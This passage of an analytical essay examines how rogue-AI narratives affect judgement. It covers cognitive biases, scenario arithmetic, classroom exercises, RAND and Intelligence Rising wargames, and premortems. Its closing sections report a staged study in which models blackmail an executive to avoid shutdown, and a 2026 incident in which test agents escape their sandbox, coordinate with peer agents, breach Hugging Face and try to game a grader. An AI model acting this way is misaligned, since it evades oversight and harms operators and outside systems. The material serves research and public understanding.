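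The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the same question in June, the rise was 0.31 and could well have been chance. If the stories were displacing concern about present harms, the other three rows should be negative. The only negative figure is the 0.42-point fall in May, which disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. In every group, people were also more worried about present harms than existential ones. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that reading about a catastrophe makes people care less about biased software or lost jobs.

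It doesn't show the effect of hearing such stories for years, or their effect on funding and laws. Ministers have limited time and research funders have fixed budgets, so one subject can crowd out another even if no citizen's concern changes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between individuals and institutions and treats the institutional question as open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines, step by step, the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from those harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment need not mean less attention to present harms.

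Stories may influence what people can picture more than what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what the student actually expected. Students easily imagined bad futures, and many mentioned *The Terminator* first. About a third used a film title as shorthand instead of describing the future in full. The students' good futures were vague, such as better healthcare and more security. Most students didn't expect the films to come true, but thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

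The interviews covered only sixty young people in one city, so the results can't be taken to represent the public. They also can't show that films caused the difference. The pattern should still interest teachers, because people who can imagine only one kind of ending can't compare it with others.

### Why an imagined event seems more likely

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic and demonstrated it in experiments with 877 people. It often works, because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when examples are easy to remember for another reason. For instance, more English words have K as their third letter than begin with K, but people tend to think the opposite because it is easier to search memory by first letters.

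A story can make an event easier to picture without making it more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the imagined event too made no further difference. The effect is real but inconsistent, and it probably matters most when people have few facts, as most viewers do about advanced AI.

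Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more probable, which is an error. Two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone, since every case of both is also a case of the one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as an outspoken former philosophy student who was concerned about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85 per cent, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

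Critics have replied that people may take "a bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which would make the answer reasonable. That objection doesn't apply to another experiment in the same article, in which no participant saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent for a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group's was 0.47 per cent for a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The longer story was less likely, but participants rated its probability more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

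Scenarios about AI become more believable in the same way. "A city loses its power supply because of an AI system" sounds rather unlikely. "An electricity company tells an AI system to cut costs, the system locks out the engineers who try to stop it, and the city loses power" sounds more likely, because each event explains the next. But the second scenario can't be more likely than the first, since every case of the second is also a case of the first.

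Detailed scenarios can distort experts' judgement too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from specialists. In experiments separate from his main forecasting work, described in *Expert Political Judgment*, he had specialists work through detailed scenarios about questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. They then gave many of the outcomes higher probabilities than before, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. For example, with invented figures, someone might begin with 70 per cent for a united Canada, 20 for a looser union and 10 for a split, and finish with 65, 45 and 30, which makes 140. Experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory were normally better forecasters, but they were more prone to this error because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

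Breaking an event into parts can also improve an estimate that was too low. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the share of American deaths due to natural causes at 58 per cent. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73 per cent, which was closer to the true share of about 92 per cent.

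Tetlock's results don't count against scenarios as such. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* proposes combining scenarios with forecasts, since scenarios help planners picture sudden changes but don't show which future is more likely. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in tournaments that ran for four years.

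### Five steps and ten routes

The arithmetic of stories can support either side. Suppose a film has five steps. An army puts a computer in charge of its missiles, the computer acquires a goal that conflicts with being switched off, it foresees the conflict, its operators reach for the switch too late, and nobody at the missile sites can stop the launch. Give each step a probability of 50 per cent and treat them as independent, so that none makes another more or less likely. The probability of the whole film is then

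0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 per cent.

If a viewer thinks each of a plot's five scenes has a 50% chance of happening, given the scenes before it, the whole plot has a 1 in 32 chance. The viewer may still leave feeling that the plot has a 50% chance, which is sixteen times too high.

But a catastrophe doesn't have to follow the film. Suppose there are ten independent routes to one, each with a probability of 3 per cent. One might involve the missiles, another a program that runs a power grid, and another an agent that copies itself to rented computers. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74 per cent. That leaves about a 26 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, which is too high for a person to feel safe just because each story is improbable.

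Both results depend heavily on the steps being independent, which is seldom realistic. An army careless enough to take the first step may well be careless about the others. If the first step still has a 50 per cent chance, but each later one has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the film's plot rises from 3 to about 33 per cent.

With the ten routes, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Suppose all of them require AI systems far more capable than any now in use, there is a 10 per cent chance of such systems, and each route would then have a 30 per cent chance of happening. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall. But in nine cases out of ten none of them can happen, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 10 per cent instead of 26 per cent.

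This makes it easy to cheat. A sceptic can split five steps into ten, leave each at 50 per cent and announce a probability of 0.1 per cent, although smaller steps should usually be more likely. An alarmed campaigner can tell one story ten times with different technical details and count it as ten separate routes. Before accepting either figure, a listener should ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and what the routes have in common. The percentages here are invented, and finding defensible ones for real systems takes formal risk assessment.

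### How to teach the story

A teacher who uses Hamilton's drone should begin by telling the class that there is no evidence anyone ran the test, but this warning may not be enough. In *Learning Errors From Fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students short stories that contained factual errors, and the students later repeated some of the errors in a general-knowledge test. Warning them beforehand that the stories contained errors didn't help. Students repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one while reading, but they still repeated some.

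Students can do much the same by going through the drone story with a pencil and marking each sentence as mechanism, assumption or plot. The scoring rule is mechanism, because the drone's behaviour follows from it. That the drone may strike when it receives no instruction is an assumption that real designers might reject. The missile sites and the communication tower are plot, and the story would work as well without them. To check their marking, students can move the mechanism to an ordinary setting, such as a warehouse where a robot earns points for each parcel and earns nothing while a supervisor has it paused. If the robot would score more by blocking the pause signal, they have identified the mechanism correctly. The exercise also helps keep students from dismissing the mechanism because the plot is silly. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that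 vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

The class should also write other endings. In Carroll's experiment, students who pictured Ford winning rated Carter's chances lower than those who pictured Carter winning, so a class that pictures only the attack will probably overestimate its likelihood. In other endings, the drone might wait because its designers treated silence as a "no", or an engineer might notice the odd scoring during a test and fix it. Good endings may need extra time, since the Budapest students were vague about theirs. But when Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) ran the Writers Room in community workshops that drew on Afrofuturism, which imagines futures from the perspective of Black history and culture, participants came up with liberating alternatives as well as warnings.

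Considering more endings can inflate the probabilities people assign to them, as it did for Tetlock's specialists. So once the endings are on the board, each student should divide 100 points among them, including a line for "something nobody here has thought of". A student who wants to give the attack another ten points must take them from another ending.

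## Team exercises built on rogue-AI scenarios

Students can write several endings to a rogue-AI story, but people who rehearse a crisis usually have to follow a plot somebody else has written. They learn little about how a real crisis would unfold, but they can learn a good deal about themselves, such as what they would want to know first and what they would need but not have. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has run dozens of tabletop exercises about advanced AI. One of them, Robot Insurgency, has a plot fairly close to *The Terminator*.

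### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run takes two hours and needs no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser who has called them together. Each player represents the interests of an office but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. An expert briefs the players and answers questions, they discuss options that their imaginary staff have drawn up, and they recommend a course of action to the president. A notetaker records what they argue about and what they wish they had.

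In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. An invented intelligence assessment describes similar attacks abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate. The players advise the president again and review their earlier recommendations.

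The four groups were very different.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

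Only 17 of the 50 participants had worked in government, including everyone in the fourth run. Three-quarters of the third group were junior analysts. A request that came up in all four runs therefore came from people with quite different experience, which makes it more interesting than if the groups had been similar.

### What the players lacked

In the first turn, the right response depended on who had carried out the attack. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players wanted a much faster way to trace an attack to its source.

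They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret options. These included stronger defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans for stopping dangerous robots and vehicles. The term "no-regret" is slightly too strong, since isolating a data centre could harm hospitals that depend on it. The players said they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have.

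The most concrete gap was in shutting machines down. All four groups wanted to shut down only the riskiest ones, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable, and they had no good list of what to protect, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own the machines, and some manufacturers are abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because a compromised robot might ignore an order sent over the network.

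Other points came up in only some of the runs. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and couldn't agree whether citizens should destroy machines that might be dangerous or leave them alone because the recovery might need them. Players in one group noticed that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks everybody planned to use to coordinate. An organiser who ran the exercise once would have had only a one in four chance of hearing about this important flaw in the plan.

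### What the script decided

AI agents escaped human control in all four runs because the expert who briefs the players announces the escape at the start of the second turn. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because people often describe the potential harm as very large, even though it is unclear how such a loss would come about. The announcement is equally probable whether rogue agents are impossible or imminent, so hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of how likely such agents are.

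The players' behaviour was not scripted, so the fact that four groups asked for a way to shut down selected machines suggests that real officials in the same position would want one too. It does not show whether the government lacks this ability. Former officials say they know of no such arrangement, which is a good reason to ask the agencies. The exercise also did not test whether a shutdown would stop a rogue agent, which is a question for engineers.

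The script also influenced what the players asked for. Smith and colleagues put robots and driverless cars in the story, so the players wanted to know how to switch them off. If the agents had emptied bank accounts, the players would probably have asked for a way to freeze payments. Smith and colleagues propose running the exercise again with a changed script, such as one that lets the players trace the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would begin to show whether faster tracing changes decisions or whether people only believe it would.

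The story's first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026. No attack of this kind happened in Los Angeles in that period, which doesn't count against the exercise because nobody offered it as a forecast.

### Needs that turn up under other scripts

If the same need comes up in exercises with different plots, it is less likely to be a product of any one plot. RAND's other exercises allow a rough comparison.

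A companion report with the same main title, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of a scenario without a rogue AI. China announces a 200-billion-dollar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, within twelve months. An American company then claims to have already built AGI and asks the US government for support. The players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to do so. Players who already worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American research, while those who already worried most about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China.

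*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises built on a more ordinary threat, criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played the cabinet of a government that had backed the model, called FlowGPT. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody could download and run, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem. The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis at all, and concluded that governments should agree on the thresholds for one beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, and wanted independent experts who could check it.

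The players in Robot Insurgency also wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, and weren't sure whether the government could do this without the companies. So players in three different plots were unhappy about how little the government could find out for itself. Only one of those plots contains a rogue AI, so it is hard to attribute the complaint to that premise. The need to trace attacks faster also recurred. In the seven Societal Warfare games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players again struggled to work out who was behind events in time to respond.

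The comparison has limits, because all these exercises use the same two-turn method and RAND or its European branch was involved in each. A larger RAND synthesis, from 2026, shares the problem. It combines observations from 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios that ranged from a cyber surprise to energy politics on the Korean peninsula. Robot Insurgency was not among them. Combining so many games should reduce the influence of any one plot, but it cannot remove the assumption in every plot that AI advances faster than governance. If players in all 26 games concluded that governments were behind, they would partly be repeating what the organisers had told them, though they could still identify where governments are furthest behind.

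### Intelligence Rising, where players write more of the plot

Players have more influence over the story in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually take part, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort between branches of AI. The teams commit to their choices at the same time, without seeing one another's, and may keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and sometimes rolling a die.

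The endings are not scripted, so patterns in them are worth examining. The company teams often told governments that safety came first and then gave it low priority in their own research. Teams stole one another's models and research secrets so regularly that some discovered only near the end that they had lost their lead. Races often ended with the losing side using force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

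These patterns do not show how often real companies and governments would behave like this, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper. They had to decide on the spot whether a team's plan worked, so their ideas about AI and world politics influenced the stories. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they had compared notes for years, so their recollections are not independent. Many players already worked on AI or were training to. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. The players, mostly Europeans and Americans, felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, although the facilitators couldn't say whether players were more accurate in the roles they played more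 confidently.

The designers wanted the game not only to explore scenarios but also to make people aware of catastrophic risks. They made the technology advance faster than they themselves expected, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. Afterwards, the designers noticed large changes in players' beliefs, but a persuasive game should produce such changes whether or not the new beliefs are true. The designers say the faster timetable turned out to be surprisingly accurate, but they learned this by watching the AI industry.

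The paper ends by recommending that governments consider strict regulation before there is a scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm, and that they look into nationalisation early. The games are weak support for this advice, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues also decided which moves succeeded. The advice may still be good, but the case for it has to rest on what they know about AI and politics from elsewhere.

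### The premortem

A team that has no facilitator or script can hold a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out, one at a time. Afterwards the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one session at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded once the chief executive retired. Few people would say that in an ordinary meeting with the chief executive in the room, but in a premortem everybody is supposed to find faults, so the person who finds a good one looks clever instead of disloyal.

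Suppose a water company plans to let an AI agent schedule its pumps. The manager asks the team to imagine that it is March 2028 and the agent has run for nine hours after they ordered it to stop, then to write down why. One engineer writes that the only person with the password was on holiday. Another writes that the order went into the supplier's queue of support requests. A third writes that the agent had started a second copy of itself for a routine job, and nobody knew about the copy. Only the third answer resembles a story about rogue AI, and the company can fix all three problems without deciding how likely rogue AI is.

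A premortem is almost the reverse of Robot Insurgency, in which RAND's scriptwriters supply the cause of the disaster and the players supply the response. The leader of a premortem supplies only the disaster, and the team has to find the causes. The team is therefore less likely to fixate on one story, though it can only think of causes that somebody in the room can imagine.

Psychologists call this way of thinking prospective hindsight, meaning that people imagine an event has already happened and then explain it. Klein wrote that it makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing *Back to the Future* (1989) by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The figure is popular in management books, but the study could not measure accuracy, because it asked people to explain invented events, which have no correct explanation. It compared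 the number and kind of reasons people gave. They gave more when they treated the outcome as certain, and it mattered little whether the event was in the past or the future. A leader who says "this plan is going to fail next year, so tell me why" should therefore do about as well as one who pretends that it already has.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later tested the whole method in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its advantages and disadvantages. This is useful if people are too confident in their plans, as they often are. But the experiment doesn't show that the new level of confidence was right, and the imagined failure isn't evidence against the plan, because the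 leader made it up.

### AI companies rehearse the day after

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's internal tests, or a person who misuses a model already on sale.

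Much of the planning Curi describes concerns the political aftermath. The planners assume that the Democrats will do well in the November 2026 midterms and then move fast to shut AI down, but will struggle because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure. The companies' main response is to educate members of Congress. They think regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. One possibility is a mandatory off switch like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

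It matters who writes the scenario, because the scenario determines which gaps an exercise can reveal. A company that rehearses a political revolt, with hostile hearings in Congress, may discover that it has too few allies there, but it won't discover that a water company has no manual pumps. Both gaps could be real, but the public has more reason to care about the second.

Many people in the industry also told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, and she writes that many leading researchers and executives think one is inevitable. OpenAI said that its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for various circumstances, and that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. The two positions are compatible, because a company can rehearse a disaster without predicting it, even if some of its staff do predict it. But the rehearsal itself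 is not evidence that a disaster is coming. If the staff have good grounds for expecting one, these must come from what they have seen their systems do, and outsiders should ask about that.

### Do fictional scenarios distort security policy?

In *The Rise of the Futurists* (2020), the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Amy Nelson are suspicious of "futurethink", the word they use for predicting the effects of AI and other new technologies from fictional scenarios. Some of their objections are those psychologists make about vivid, detailed stories in general. They add that planners tend to anchor on a single scenario, which becomes the starting point for every later estimate, and that this can happen even when an agency has commissioned several. Frightening scenarios make matters worse, because frightened people tend to treat possible events as probable.

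Their most serious criticism is that exotic scenarios crowd out more likely ones. They cite an argument by Nancy Kanwisher that this happened in nuclear planning. In 1960, 90 per cent of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. Installing remote off switches in robots and vehicles as a precaution could also create a new danger, since a hacker who gained control of them could stop a city's ambulances. Robot Insurgency players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed such switches.

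Rich Girven, who helps run RAND's exercises, wrote after 52 runs of nine scenarios that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness." This answers the charge of false prediction well. It explains, for instance, why Robot Insurgency can be worthwhile even though its date has passed. It doesn't answer the charge of crowding out, because preparation also takes time and money. A hospital that has time for four drills a year and uses them all for rogue AI is treating fire drills as less important, even if it doesn't mean to.

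Montgomery and Nelson want planners to keep using scenarios. They think it is better to examine fictional futures deliberately than to let half-remembered ones influence policy unnoticed. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, for showing that hospitals had no spare capacity, that state and federal authorities would clash, and that policymakers had few options.

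Dark Winter also shows which results of an exercise can remain useful when the scenario's assumptions are doubtful. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect about ten others. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach (2001), in *Transmission Potential of Smallpox in Contemporary Populations*, put the figure between 3.5 and 6. How quickly the players ran out of vaccine depended heavily on that number, so nobody should have used that result to decide how much vaccine to buy. The shortage of hospital beds, however, would be a problem in almost any large epidemic. An organisation with little time for drills could favour scenarios likely to reveal gaps that matter in many emergencies.

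Montgomery and Nelson also want scenarios to change as little as possible about the present and to avoid heroic assumptions about technology. This rule would exclude many implausible scenarios, but it also favours slow change, and AI has changed fast. If Intelligence Rising's designers had applied it strictly when they settled on their timetable in 2019 and 2020, they might well have chosen a slower one, which would have made the game less accurate. The rule works better if designers apply it to people and institutions, which change slowly, and try several speeds for the technology.

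### The exercise that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers meanwhile checked the data coming directly from the warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and the alert ended after about six minutes. The US General Accounting Office reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. NORAD afterwards set up a separate site for its tests.

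The test data were dangerous because they were realistic, as designers of tests and exercises try to make them, and nothing marked them as a test once they reached the live screens. Written reports of exercises carry a milder version of the same risk. Smith and colleagues write that the agents had begun to act on their own, "such as taking control of factories", and anyone reading this in RAND's report knows that it describes a script. If an aide copies the sentence into a briefing and leaves out the first page, it will read as a report of something that happened, much as Colonel Hamilton's drone story did. A report can reduce the risk by saying beside each statement where it came from.

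| Statement from Robot Insurgency | Where it came from | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI agents attacked American infrastructure | The script | Use it to understand the exercise, and never as a sign that such an attack is likely |
| All four groups wanted to shut down selected systems | Notes on what the players did | Expect real officials to want the same |
| The government is poorly able to do this | The players' opinion | Ask the agencies responsible |
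| Off switches should be a physical part of the machine | A suggestion from some players | Have engineers build one and try to defeat it |

In 1979 the officers could check against satellites and radars that did not depend on the test data. A legislator who reads about runaway agents in a briefing similarly needs information about real AI systems' behavior that does not come from the people who wrote the scenario.

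## From scenario to evidence: tests and incidents

Most rogue-AI stories depend on the premise that a system will do something its operators have forbidden if that helps it complete its task. Evidence about whether real systems behave this way comes in four grades, based on how much of the situation someone set up beforehand.

### Four grades of evidence

An argument about incentives, such as the arithmetic of Hamilton's drone, can be made without an AI system. In a staged test, researchers put a real system into an invented situation designed to elicit misbehavior. In a realistic test, they give the system ordinary work with real tools, add nothing designed to elicit misbehavior, and count what it does. An incident is unplanned and unexpected.

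| Grade | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about incentives | A drone scores more by cutting its control link than by obeying | A scoring rule favours disobedience | Whether any system has learned to disobey |
| Staged test | An email assistant in an invented company reads that it is about to be replaced | A real system can misbehave, and certain conditions set it off | How often those conditions occur outside the test |
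| Realistic test | Agents write software while monitors search their records for rule-breaking | How often a system breaks rules in that kind of work | Whether it would do so in other work |
| Unplanned incident | Agents leave a test and enter another company's computers | It has happened, despite the safeguards in place | How common it is, and which of several causes mattered |

For some purposes, a staged test is better evidence than an incident. Researchers can change one condition and run the test again, whereas investigators of an accident have to separate several causes in a single event and have no other case to compare it to.

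OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something close to a realistic test, in which the agents had not been told a story about being replaced. The company searched the records of a training run for cases of agents probing off-limits systems, and found that such cases became more common as the run went on. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software, obtained the original through a flaw in the testing system and handed in a copy. It received a high reward, and such rewards may have taught the model to do more of the same. But OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight to find this sort of behaviour, so the search could easily have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

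### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known staged test comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model's goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read emails showing that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

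Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail rarer but did not eliminate it. The researchers said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

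These results show that a model trained to be helpful can act against its employer. But the 96 per cent is the share of runs in one carefully built scenario, and a deadline, a grievance and a compromising secret rarely appear together in an office assistant's inbox.

Christopher Summerfield, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs were copied from Nim's teachers. Summerfield and colleagues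 think that research on AI "scheming" repeats the mistakes of that period by relying too much on anecdotes, describing behaviour in words that imply human motives, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They want researchers to state hypotheses in advance and use proper control conditions.

The criticism applies only partly to the blackmail study, which reports rates instead of anecdotes and includes a control. Lynch and colleagues had conceded some of it, writing that they had left the models few options besides failure and harm. They also compared the emails to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a pistol shown in the first act must go off later. A model that has learned from millions of stories might treat the affair in the emails as a cue to complete the plot with blackmail.

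One result counts against this explanation. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If it were only completing a plot, it should have blackmailed at least as often when it recognised the plot as fiction. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the conclusions weren't randomly assigned, and whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

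Defenders of staged tests can also point to the tests' purpose. Engineers who want to find a failure before it does damage need only one case they can reproduce, however contrived. The study is very good for this heuristic use. The criticism is much more serious when somebody cites the 96 per cent as a forecast.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

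OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had relaxed the safeguards it applies to its public products to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared piece of internal software, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers.

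OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual filters for hacking requests switched off.

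Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, or 22 per cent, but these accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could neither solve a problem nor give up looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the answers quickly, but believed that an automated grader would also check how they had got them, so they spent days trying to learn how the grader worked and fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

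The two accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly, though neither involves hatred of people or a wish to survive. Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's investigation, that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about the grader. METR's account is probably more accurate, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers.

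The agents' written reasoning also bears on the sixth premise of the Skynet argument, that nothing in the system outweighs its reason to carry on. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but that it served the goal. Another stopped because it had no permission to harm outside systems. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly from a general tendency to help their "peers". Their reasoning therefore included something like a rule, but it often failed to stop them.

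METR's investigators describe several limits to their findings. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark a removal. Because they had over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they sometimes lied.

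Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes therefore applies to incidents as well as staged tests. Quotations in which agents exclaim over finding one another are vivid, but AI assistants picked many of them from a very large collection. The counts of agents and messages are firmer evidence. So is the finding that at least 96 transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases METR saw were small trials.

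The investigators had also agreed not to examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to cover these questions.

### What came out later

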